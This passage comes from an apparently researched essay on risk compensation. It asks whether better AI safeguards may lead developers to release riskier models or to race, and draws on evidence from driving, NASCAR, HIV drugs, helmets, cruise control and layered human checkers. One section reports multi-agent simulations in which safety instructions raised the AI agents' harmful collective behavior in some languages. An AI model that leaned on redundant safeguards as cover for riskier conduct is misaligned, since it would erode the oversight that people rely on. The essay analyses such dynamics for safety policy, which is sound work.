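| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? |
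|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | −130 | No |
| 10% | 5 | −30 | Yes |
| 2% | 9 | 10 | Yes |

Alignment work that reduces the risk from 30% to 10% makes society worse off, because the developer then releases a system it would otherwise have kept off the market. Further work that reduces the risk to 2% makes the release worthwhile for both the developer and society. None of this requires the developer to misjudge the risk. Guest and colleagues treat false confidence as a separate problem, although it can lead a developer by accident into the valley, where release benefits the developer but not society.

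Regulators or the public can also push a developer into the valley if they accept too much risk. The same problem can arise before a release, when a company decides whether to train a system that could be dangerous even in the laboratory. Guest and colleagues suggest preventing it with licenses that let a regulator block a release, and with tighter security so that a reckless group can't steal a model and deploy it. They think such measures can manage the problem well enough for alignment work to remain very valuable.

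### Two labs in a race

Competition can lead labs to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 20, and each can build a cautious system or a bold one. If they choose the same kind, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 10. If only one builds a bold system, that lab wins. Either lab's system can cause a disaster, and each lab loses 100 per disaster.

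In an example with two rival labs, a cautious system has a 3% chance of causing a disaster and a bold one has an 18% chance. Whatever its rival does, a lab that switches from cautious to bold gains 10 in expected winnings but loses 15 from the added risk, so both labs stay cautious. Researchers then share a breakthrough that cuts each risk by two-thirds. A lab that switches still gains 10 but now loses only 5, so both labs go bold, and each system's chance of causing a disaster rises from 3% to 6%.

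| Safety knowledge | Risk, cautious system | Risk, bold system | Both labs choose | Chance of a disaster | Expected payoff per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 3% | 18% | Cautious | about 6% | 4 |
| After it | 1% | 6% | Bold | about 12% | −2 |
| After a second one | 0.33% | 2% | Bold | about 4% | 6 |

The first breakthrough doubles the chance of a disaster, though it would have cut that chance to about 2% if the labs had stayed cautious. Both labs are worse off, but neither can improve its position by returning to caution alone. A lab with no rival would win the prize with either system, so it would stay cautious and the breakthrough would make it safer.

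Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a more general model of this choice between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that, in this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But a net increase in risk, as in the example above, requires the restrictive assumptions that the breakthrough works at every level of performance and that the rule that decides who wins takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore supports the claim that racing reduces the benefits of safety work more strongly than the claim that safety work does net harm.

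### When shared safety knowledge still lowers risk

Like Trammell's model with a maximum capability, this one has a "performance boundary", where higher performance would be too expensive. Safety improvements always reduce risk for companies already at this boundary, so safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. In the example above, a prize of 40 would have made both labs bold from the start. The first breakthrough would then have cut the chance of a disaster from about 33% to 12%.

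If companies start out more cautious, risk is sure to fall only after an improvement large enough to bring them to the boundary. If the safety research also makes higher performance possible, companies will still compensate somewhat, though probably less than when they are far from the boundary.

When knowledge also helps a rival catch up, its effect on risk depends on the rivalry. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, the lagging state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, so helping it can increase the danger. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the lagging state may cut corners to win, and catching up makes it less reckless.

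Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leading state shares technical discoveries, and in return the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In their model, this can reduce risk without an outside enforcer because both states do better by keeping the agreement. When winning is very valuable, however, the bargain works only if the gap between them is of certain sizes.

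### Safety research that improves capabilities

A separate objection is that some safety research directly helps developers build more capable AI. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. Training GPT-4 on human ratings, for example, made it more useful as well as less likely to help with harmful requests. A more useful model can earn its developer more money to spend on the next one. Research into how models work internally can also suggest better designs.

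Safety work can raise risk even if nobody takes more risk in response to better protection. For example, a training method that made a model more useful but no safer could speed up AI development. A classifier that only blocks dangerous requests adds nothing to the model's abilities, but it could lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Researchers can address the first problem by limiting the spread of findings that would help build dangerous systems, but that won't stop a developer from releasing a system in the dangerous valley.

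The two effects can also reinforce each other. Guest and colleagues note that a developer will use a safer system in more situations, which makes it more useful and can bring in money for more capable systems.

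## Observational evidence from driving, motor racing and medicine

Economic theory predicts that people will respond to better protection, but it doesn't predict how much. Researchers have measured the response for about fifty years, mostly on roads, because governments count traffic deaths carefully and introduce safety rules on known dates. Most of the better-designed studies find that riskier behavior offsets part of the safety benefit, or they detect no offset. The largest offsets are among racing drivers, who have unusually strong reasons to go faster.

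### Peltzman's forecast of deaths without regulation

In the 1960s the US government began requiring safety devices in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without them.

Sam Peltzman's 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, compared actual US road deaths up to 1972 with the number predicted by a statistical model. Peltzman fitted the model to deaths from 1947 to 1965, before the federal rules, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers.

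The two were about the same, so Peltzman concluded that drivers' behavior had cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Fewer car occupants had died than he projected, but more pedestrians had, and there were more nonfatal accidents. This would be expected if drivers had become more aggressive, since seat belts protect drivers but not pedestrians. However, according to the abstract quoted by LibreTexts, the shift toward pedestrian deaths appeared only in the figures over time and not when Peltzman compared states.

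Peltzman was most confident about the overall result. A chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens with his statement that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". But this conclusion depends entirely on the forecast of how many people would have died without the safety devices. If the model projected 50,000 deaths and the true number would have been 60,000, the comparison would omit 10,000 saved lives.

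Critics therefore concentrated on Peltzman's model. H. C. Joksch, in an exchange published as Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), reconstructed its equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident record.

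Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that the death rates combined different kinds of road user. Growth in motorcycling, for example, could raise deaths outside cars even if nobody drove a car differently. Robertson adjusted the model for cars' and motorcycles' involvement in crashes, removed measures he considered misleading, and found that regulation had reduced deaths without affecting pedestrian deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Robert Crandall and John Graham used a variant of the model in 1984 and found a partial offset.

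These reanalyses differ on whether drivers compensated at all, but they all found that regulation saved lives. They do not support Peltzman's conclusion that compensation fully offset the benefit, even when they use versions of his own model.

### Seat belt laws across US states

A better test became possible when US states began passing seat belt laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. Researchers could now compare states that had a law with states that didn't have one yet, instead of forecasting what would have happened without a law. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) used this variation to study all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

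Cohen and Einav first estimated how much each law increased belt use, mostly from surveys in which observers at intersections counted who was wearing a belt. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement) raised use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else (secondary enforcement) raised it by about 11 points. They then estimated how the added belt use affected deaths.

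The two steps matter because people may buckle up more where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, and used only the changes in belt use that the laws explained, they found that raising belt use by a tenth, say from 50% to 55%, cut deaths among car occupants by about 1.3%. In a simple comparison without these steps, states with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. That looks like strong evidence for the Peltzman effect, and some earlier researchers had read similar results that way.

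Cohen and Einav tested for risk compensation by looking at deaths among people outside cars, whom a driver's seat belt can affect only by changing how the driver behaves. They found no statistically significant effect of seat belts on these deaths. They also found no significant effect on the number of accidents, using a smaller dataset from 17 states.

A result like this does not rule out a modest effect. If the true effects were at Cohen and Einav's central estimate for occupants and the unfavorable end of the 95% range for everyone else, added deaths outside cars would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved in one version of their model and two-fifths in the other, leaving most of the benefit. In one version, deaths outside cars rose by roughly 8% after states adopted primary enforcement. The increase disappeared in the other version, and Cohen and Einav doubted that belt use was the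 cause.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) replicated the study in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and deaths outside cars didn't change in the main models. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed significantly more deaths outside cars after a state upgraded its law. They noted that this would be consistent with risk compensation. The evidence that seat belt laws save occupants' lives is therefore stronger than the evidence that they don't harm others.

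Adrian Lund and Paul Zador observed drivers in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia when Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law in the 1980s. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland but barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Lund and Zador measured speed, following distance, left turns in front of traffic, and stopping at amber lights. Behavior changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways.

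### The gap between crash tests and death rates

Some economists still think that drivers offset much of the benefit of seat belts by taking more risks. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests and studies of accident reports credit belts with reducing deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of around 10%. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore changes in driving and look only at people who have crashed.

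The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, however. The 40% to 60% is the reduction in risk for a person who puts on a belt, whereas Cohen and Einav measured how total deaths respond to a proportional rise in belt use. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45% and half of all people wear one, raising use from 50% to 55% should reduce deaths by about 2.9%. Cohen and Einav found 1.3%, so a little over half of the expected benefit is missing, a smaller gap than it appears from the headline numbers.

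Riskier driving could explain the missing part of the expected benefit, but so could who obeys a new law. Careful drivers are more likely to comply, and they were already less likely to crash. If riskier driving were the main reason, deaths among people outside cars should have risen, and there is little sign that they did.

The evidence for compensation is stronger for some other devices. A 2006 study by Maheshri, Winston and the engineer Fred Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. A well-known trial with Munich taxis also examined antilock brakes.

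### Racing drivers

Motor racing removes many of the differences that make ordinary roads hard to study. In NASCAR, the main US stock car series, the cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory, and officials usually stop races when it rains. The economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that these conditions made it possible to see how the same drivers on the same tracks respond to safer cars.

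Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) analyzed NASCAR races. The races took place from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). As cars became safer, drivers became more reckless and there were more accidents. But drivers' chance of injury still fell, according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, so the recklessness offset only part of the benefit of safer cars.

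Todd Nesbit then predicted in Jayski's *Study* (2007) that crashes would settle at a higher rate once drivers got used to the Car of Tomorrow, a safer vehicle NASCAR was about to introduce. Andrew Maness later examined 662 races from 1994 to 2013. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, reports his estimate that the combination of the new car, a head and neck restraint and energy-absorbing track walls led to 3.6% more wrecked vehicles. That fits Nesbit's forecast, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the car.

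Maness also estimated that a 10% improvement in driver safety makes competitors up to 3.8% more reckless. If the chance of injury in each crash falls by 10% and the number of crashes rises by 3.8%, a season that would have had 100 injuries has about 93 instead of 90. The extra crashes cancel roughly a third of the safety benefit.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found strong evidence that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. By their account, which Econlib quotes, serious injuries to drivers almost vanished while accidents per race increased. Even if riskier driving cancels only part of the drivers' safety gain, it could therefore leave spectators worse off than before. Peltzman thought he saw this pattern in pedestrian deaths, but it has better support in racing than on public roads.

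*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers fully offset the safety changes made from 1963 to 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made accidents less deadly than to safety changes in general. At least for racing drivers, who had good reason to think about dying in a crash, this contradicts Leonard Evans's view that people hardly react to equipment that makes crashes less deadly.

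Racing should produce larger offsets than commuting. A racing driver can turn a small increase in speed into a better finishing position and more prize money, while a commuter might save a minute. Racing drivers also know exactly what equipment they have and face no speed limit for most of the race. When one driver takes more risks, the others may have to do the same to keep up. If offsets are usually partial even under these conditions, ordinary drivers are unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of a safety device.

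### Vaccines and HIV prevention drugs

Medical researchers have looked for risk compensation in sexual behavior. When health authorities recommended vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, some parents and commentators worried that the vaccine would encourage sex. Anupam Jena, Dana Goldman and Seth Seabury tested this in 2015 with US insurance records. They counted other sexually transmitted infections, which the vaccine does not prevent, in the year before and the year after vaccination.

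| Group | Girls | Infections per 1,000, year before | Infections per 1,000, year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 21,610 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Not vaccinated | 186,501 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The vaccinated girls already had more infections before vaccination, and infections rose in both groups as the girls got older, so comparing the groups only in the second year would make the vaccine seem harmful. The increase was about 5% larger among the vaccinated, well within the range of chance. The true difference could still be as large as 38%, so the data rule out a large change in behavior more convincingly than a small one.

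HIV prevention drugs are a harder test, because people take them specifically to have sex more safely. In the PROUD trial, which Sheena McCormack and colleagues reported in 2016, clinics in England gave 544 gay and bisexual men and transgender women a daily pill either immediately or after a year's delay. Participants knew whether they had the drug, so those who had it could respond to being protected. Such a response would be hard to detect in a trial where nobody knows who has the real pill.

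Three people in the immediate group caught HIV during the first year, compared with 20 in the delayed group. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups, although more people in the immediate group reported sex without condoms with ten or more partners. Some participants may therefore have compensated, but far too little to cancel the protection.

Behavior changed more when use of the drugs became widespread. Martin Holt and colleagues surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney between 2013 and 2017, and found that use of the drugs rose from 2% to 24% while consistent condom use with casual partners fell from 46% to 31%. Yet new HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men in New South Wales, which includes Sydney, fell by about a quarter in the year after a large program began distributing the drugs. Less condom use can still spread other infections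 that the drugs don't prevent, so a measure can reduce the danger it targets while increasing people's exposure to another.

### Wilde's target and the long-run death rates

Partial offsets fit Peltzman's theory but not Gerald Wilde's claim that risk eventually returns to its target. Maheshri and Winston report that the US automobile death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. At that pace, the 2010 rate would be about 6% of the 1920 rate. The decline then stopped, and LibreTexts suggests that phone use while driving may be one reason.

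US road deaths per person, the measure Wilde preferred, also fell by more than half between the start of federal regulation in the 1960s and 2012. Americans drove many more miles per person by 2012, so the risk per hour on the road must have fallen even further unless they were driving far faster.

The seat belt studies also weaken the argument that compensation takes more time to appear. Anderson and colleagues found that occupant deaths per mile were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and nearly 9% lower after four years or more. If drivers had been gradually returning to their earlier level of risk, the benefit should have shrunk.

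Wilde's best evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Road deaths dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years. Wilde argued that drivers had felt endangered and taken more care until they got used to the change. This is good evidence that people respond to the risk they perceive. But it doesn't establish that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because anyone who becomes cautious in unfamiliar conditions will relax as the conditions become familiar.

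In 1998, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued that the record of successful safety measures contradicts Wilde's theory. Its supporters can still attribute each lasting improvement to a lower target level of risk, but Evans considered this kind of defense untestable.

### Motives and missing cases

Death and infection rates can show that behavior changed, but not why. A NASCAR driver who crashes more often in a safer car may have judged that the extra speed is worth the risk, may overestimate how much the car protects him, or may be reacting to rivals who have started to drive harder. Only the overestimate is false confidence. Better information would help correct it, but would do little about a deliberate trade-off or pressure from competitors.

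Researchers also miss people who change their behavior without being harmed. Maheshri and Winston criticize road safety studies that rely on police accident reports because those reports leave out trips that ended safely. If belted drivers become more willing to go out in a snowstorm, a study of crashes can show how many drivers survived but not how many more trips they made. Reports of AI incidents have the same limitation unless the company also discloses how much people used the system and for what.

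### Hedlund's four conditions

In 2000 the road safety researcher James Hedlund reviewed this literature and proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. People know the safety measure is there, they notice its effect on them, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they have enough control over the situation to do so.

Hedlund's four conditions fit the pattern of results fairly well. Racing drivers meet all four. Seat belts are visible, but most commuters gain little from driving faster and have to deal with traffic and speed limits. A 12-year-old who gets an HPV vaccine may not know what it prevents, and is unlikely to have been avoiding sex because of the virus. The conditions help identify where to look for an offset, but they don't give its size.

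| Condition | AI developers | AI users |
|---|---|---|
| They know about the measure | Yes, because they build and test it | Often not, unless it blocks a request or the company advertises it |
| They notice its effect | Yes, through test results, incidents and complaints about refusals | They notice refusals and requests for approval more than harm avoided |
| They have a motive to change | Strong, because a more capable or more widely available model can bring in revenue and beat a rival | It varies, but handing over more work or checking less saves time |
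| They have control | Considerable, within the law and their own safety rules | Considerable for individuals, less for employees who must follow company policy |

By these criteria, AI developers are more like racing drivers than commuters, so seat belt studies may understate how strongly developers would respond to a new safeguard. This inference is based on other fields rather than measurements of developers' behavior, and it applies only to developers that are holding back because of safety concerns.

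Users are harder to classify. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has little to gain from taking more risk, while a programmer who lets an AI agent work unattended can save hours. Even a user who has never heard of safety classifiers may become less careful because the company says its product is safe.

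## Controlled experiments on protection and risk-taking

In population studies, careful people may be more likely to choose protection, which makes its effect on behavior hard to isolate. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning protection at random. In such trials, drivers have clearly taken more risks when given equipment that makes a car handle better. The evidence that helmets make cyclists reckless is much weaker.

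### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer on a slippery road. In the early 1980s, when few cars had these brakes, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned drivers in a Munich taxi fleet to cars with or without them, as they report in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The trial tested Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts no lasting benefit from better brakes.

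*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wilde's account of the trial gives a total of 747 accidents. Even with that many, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, because chance alone could make the two rates differ by about 15% if each half of the fleet had an equal share of the accidents.

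The observations of driving suggest that riskier driving offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Drivers with these brakes drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often got into situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, and another was overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions, which is false confidence.

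In another year of records, the two groups again had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should help most. According to Wilde, accidents across the fleet fell sharply that year, after the company began charging drivers for part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. The company applied both measures to every driver at once, so the trial can't prove that they caused the fall. But Peltzman and Wilde would both have predicted a fall, since the charge made risky driving more expensive.

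Crash statistics for private cars were also disappointing. The US road safety agency NHTSA describes studies in which an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Drivers may have gone faster, or they may have steered off the road because the brakes let them keep steering during hard braking. The observers in Munich saw the change in driving directly, which isn't possible with crash records.

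### Showing drivers what the brakes can do

In a Canadian experiment, Grant and Smiley tested 81 people in cars with and without anti-lock brakes to see whether drivers respond more when they have seen the protection work. Those who had experienced the extra control from the brakes drove faster around a curve, accelerated faster and pressed the brake pedal harder than those who had not. This result supports James Hedlund's condition that people must notice a measure's effect before they compensate for it.

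In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road between the city and the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, and those without by 2.8 seconds. At 60 kilometers an hour, that is 10 meters closer. The study was observational, so the drivers may have differed in other ways, but the result matches that of the Munich trial, which used random assignment.

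Changes to the road itself can have similar effects. Ward and Wilde improved the view of the track at an unguarded railway crossing and compared it with a crossing they left alone. Drivers approached the improved crossing faster, and the researchers found no net safety benefit. In Norway, Assum and colleagues recorded the speeds of more than 270,000 vehicles before and after lights were installed on a section of road. Drivers sped up and said they were somewhat less alert, but the researchers concluded that the lighting still made the road safer.

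All these measures make driving easier as well as safer. A driver who can see farther or stop sooner can go faster without feeling any closer to a crash. A bicycle helmet only reduces injury in a crash, so it is a better test of whether feeling protected is enough to change behavior.

### The helmet and the balloon

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet could make people take more risks even where it offers no protection. They told 80 volunteers that an eye tracker would follow their gaze during computer tasks. They randomly assigned 39 to wear the tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. The tracker didn't work, and nobody described the helmet as safety equipment.

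The volunteers then inflated 30 balloons on a screen. Each pump earned imaginary money, but a balloon could burst on any pump up to the 128th, and the volunteer then lost the money it had earned. The measure of risk-taking was the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst. Helmet wearers averaged 40.4 pumps and cap wearers 31.1, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. Helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences. The two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety.

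Taking more risk made sense in this game, so the experiment measured boldness rather than recklessness. If every bursting point is equally likely, the best strategy is to stop at 64 pumps, and both groups stopped far too early. Someone who always stopped at 40 would burst more balloons than someone who always stopped at 31, but would earn about 18% more.

The sample was also small. The 95% range for the difference is about 2 to 16 pumps, so the true effect could be slight. Gamble and Walker planned a sample that could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and statistically significant results from such samples tend to overstate the effect. They measured risk-taking and thrill-seeking only once, with the headgear on, so they could not check whether the groups had differed beforehand. The experimenter who fitted the headgear knew which group each person was in.

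The researchers suggested that the helmet had made people think of safety without realizing it, an effect psychologists call priming. This would differ from ordinary risk compensation, in which people respond to protection they know they have. A similar claim about priming has failed a larger test. Nine studies had reported that reminders of God encourage risk-taking, supposedly because people expect divine protection. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking* repeated two of those studies with a total of 1,104 participants, following plans registered in advance, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the helmet result, but it is a reason to repeat the helmet study with many more people before relying on it.

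### Experiments with cyclists on the road

In Norway, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had people cycle down a steep hill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more slowly without one, while people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode at about the same speed either way.

Some writers cited this as evidence of risk compensation. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, called that conclusion false and said others had cited it uncritically. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, likewise argued that slowing down after taking a helmet off doesn't show that people speed up after putting one on. Their objection is strongest for laws requiring helmets, because a new law mostly affects people who don't already wear one, and in this experiment those people did not speed up. The regular users' results still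 show that protection can affect behavior once people are used to it, and a single afternoon is too short to tell whether new users would eventually respond the same way.

Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behavior. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Those two came from the same laboratory, and one was the balloon experiment.

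That count makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, and many of them compared people who wear helmets with people who don't. Helmet wearers were less likely to ride drunk or break traffic rules, for example, but cautious people may be more likely to buy helmets. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. None of the three supported compensation, and they deserve more weight than the other twenty.

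### How other people respond to someone's protection

In the second supportive study, Ian Walker rode a bicycle equipped to measure how closely cars passed, and found that drivers left less room on average when he wore a helmet. Jake Olivier, who also worked on the 2019 review, reanalyzed the data with a colleague. They found that the difference was small and disappeared when they looked only at whether drivers had left at least one meter.

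During the COVID-19 pandemic, some officials feared that face masks would lead people to stand closer together. Early in the pandemic, Gyula Seres and colleagues ran a field experiment in Berlin with 300 people joining lines. In randomly chosen trials, the experimenter ahead of them wore a mask, and people stood farther away in those trials. In a separate survey, respondents thought that masked people wanted more distance, but not that they were more likely to be infectious. A visible precaution can therefore make others more careful if they take it as a request for care. The experiment did not test whether people keep less distance when they wear a mask themselves.

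### Drivers who supervise an automatic system

Experiments with adaptive cruise control are closer to the position of someone who supervises an AI system. This equipment keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, and the driver must take over when it can't cope. Vrolix describes several tests:

| Researchers | Test | Result with adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Simulator, with a line of stopped cars that the system couldn't detect | Drivers reacted too late and hit the stopped cars more often than unassisted drivers |
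| Stanton and colleagues | The system failed while following another car | 4 of 12 drivers hit the car ahead |
| Rudin-Brown and Parker | Test track, 18 drivers who had to respond to brake lights ahead | Drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often |

The drivers in Nilsson's study knew about the system's limitations but had trouble recognizing when they had to take over. An office worker who knows that an AI agent makes mistakes could have the same difficulty, because they still wouldn't know which piece of work is wrong.

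These experiments are small, and cruise control is mainly a convenience. Drivers who used it may have become less attentive because they had less to do, whether or not they felt protected. To test whether feeling protected or having less to do makes people less attentive when they use AI, an experimenter would have to keep the work the same and change only what people are told about the safeguards.

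### Tests on language models

Researchers have also looked for risk compensation in AI models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including risk compensation. They used 200 situations that a manager might face, such as deciding whether to move a drug into a larger trial. For each test, they wrote two versions of a decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias, then compared the model's answers.

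The score runs from −1 to 1 and, in the simplest case, is the difference between the two answers, divided by the larger answer. A model that chose a risk level of 40% without a safeguard and 60% with one would have a score with an absolute value of one-third. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

Whether risk compensation belongs on a list of biases is debatable. A manager who accepts more risk after a real improvement in safety may be making a sensible trade, as Peltzman's drivers were. A model could also give such an answer because it learned from human writing in which managers accept more risk. The models tested date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

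*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) studied groups of ten AI agents that talked with one another. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment.) Fukui gave some agents in each group extra instructions to behave safely and ethically, then scored the group on an index of harmful collective behavior. Raising the share of agents with these instructions lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese.

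In a larger set of simulations covering 16 languages, the instructions helped in eight and had no effect or made things worse in the other eight. Fukui then told agents to think as individuals, but those agents became the main source of the problems the instruction was meant to reduce. In a final test with three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all three, while the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

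Fukui compares the reversal in Japanese to risk homeostasis. But the simulations don't show that any agent took more risk because it judged its situation to be safer. The instructions may instead have changed how the agents talked, for example by encouraging vague appeals to harmony over objections to a specific wrong. That would be a harmful side effect of a safeguard rather than risk compensation, though still a good reason to test safeguards in more than one language.

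Neither study is evidence about AI developers. A model answering a question about an imaginary manager has no product to sell, no competitors, and nothing to lose if the decision goes badly. Agents in a simulated conversation don't decide whether to release a model or how many people should review its output.

### From volunteers to companies

Experiments with volunteers can show that protection causes a change in behavior, and sometimes which feature of the protection matters. The size of the change is harder to apply to a company. Developers could compensate more than volunteers inflating a simulated balloon because they have much more to gain from taking risks, or less because they have specialists, written rules and time to reconsider.

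Volunteers in the laboratory studies also get more feedback than AI developers would get about rare disasters. A volunteer in the balloon game who stopped where the average participant did would burst seven to nine of the 30 balloons, and could learn from each one. If a developer releases ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, and the developer may then overestimate its safeguards. Repetition corrects false confidence only when failures are common enough to notice. The Munich trial is more informative on this point than the laboratory studies, because its drivers used the brakes for years and had real accidents, but those accidents were far more frequent than disasters would be in this example.

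Nobody can randomly assign safeguards to enough AI companies to repeat the Munich trial. But a company could run an experiment on its own decision-makers by giving them test results for an imaginary model and describing an extra safeguard to a random half. If the safeguard would reduce the risk, a greater willingness to release the model could be reasonable. The experiment would be more revealing if the test results showed that the safeguard catches nothing the other layers miss. Any added willingness to release the model would then be false confidence.

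## Theory and experiments on redundant checkers

Drivers and cyclists respond to protection that other people have built, but in a layered system some of the protection consists of people, who can respond to one another. A guard with many colleagues may patrol less, and a reviewer may read faster if someone else will read the same case. Experiments have found this reduced effort in only some kinds of double check. In most of the experiments, two checkers still caught more errors than one did.

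### Why more guards might mean less security

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure through common-mode failures, social shirking or overcompensation. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his reasoning.

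In a common-mode failure, one fault disables every component. An extra jet engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, a plane with one engine has a 10% chance of crashing, a plane with two has an 8.2% chance, and a plane with three has an 11.5% chance. Real engines fail far less often, but 10% keeps the arithmetic simple. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided that two engines would be safer than three or more on its 777.

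Among guards, the equivalent danger is a traitor. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Officials had sent extra security staff to her home after death threats, but two of her guards, one of them newly added to the team, killed her. Guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts in one database covering guarded non-nuclear sites.

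Social shirking depends on people knowing that others share the task, so it has no equivalent in engines. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but nobody knows what a smaller group would have found, and reviewers who study the same drawings can all miss the same fault however hard they work.

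A clearer case of diffused responsibility came before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that Hasan had been writing to a foreign terrorist. Bunn and Sagan report that each office thought the other was monitoring the messages, and neither was.

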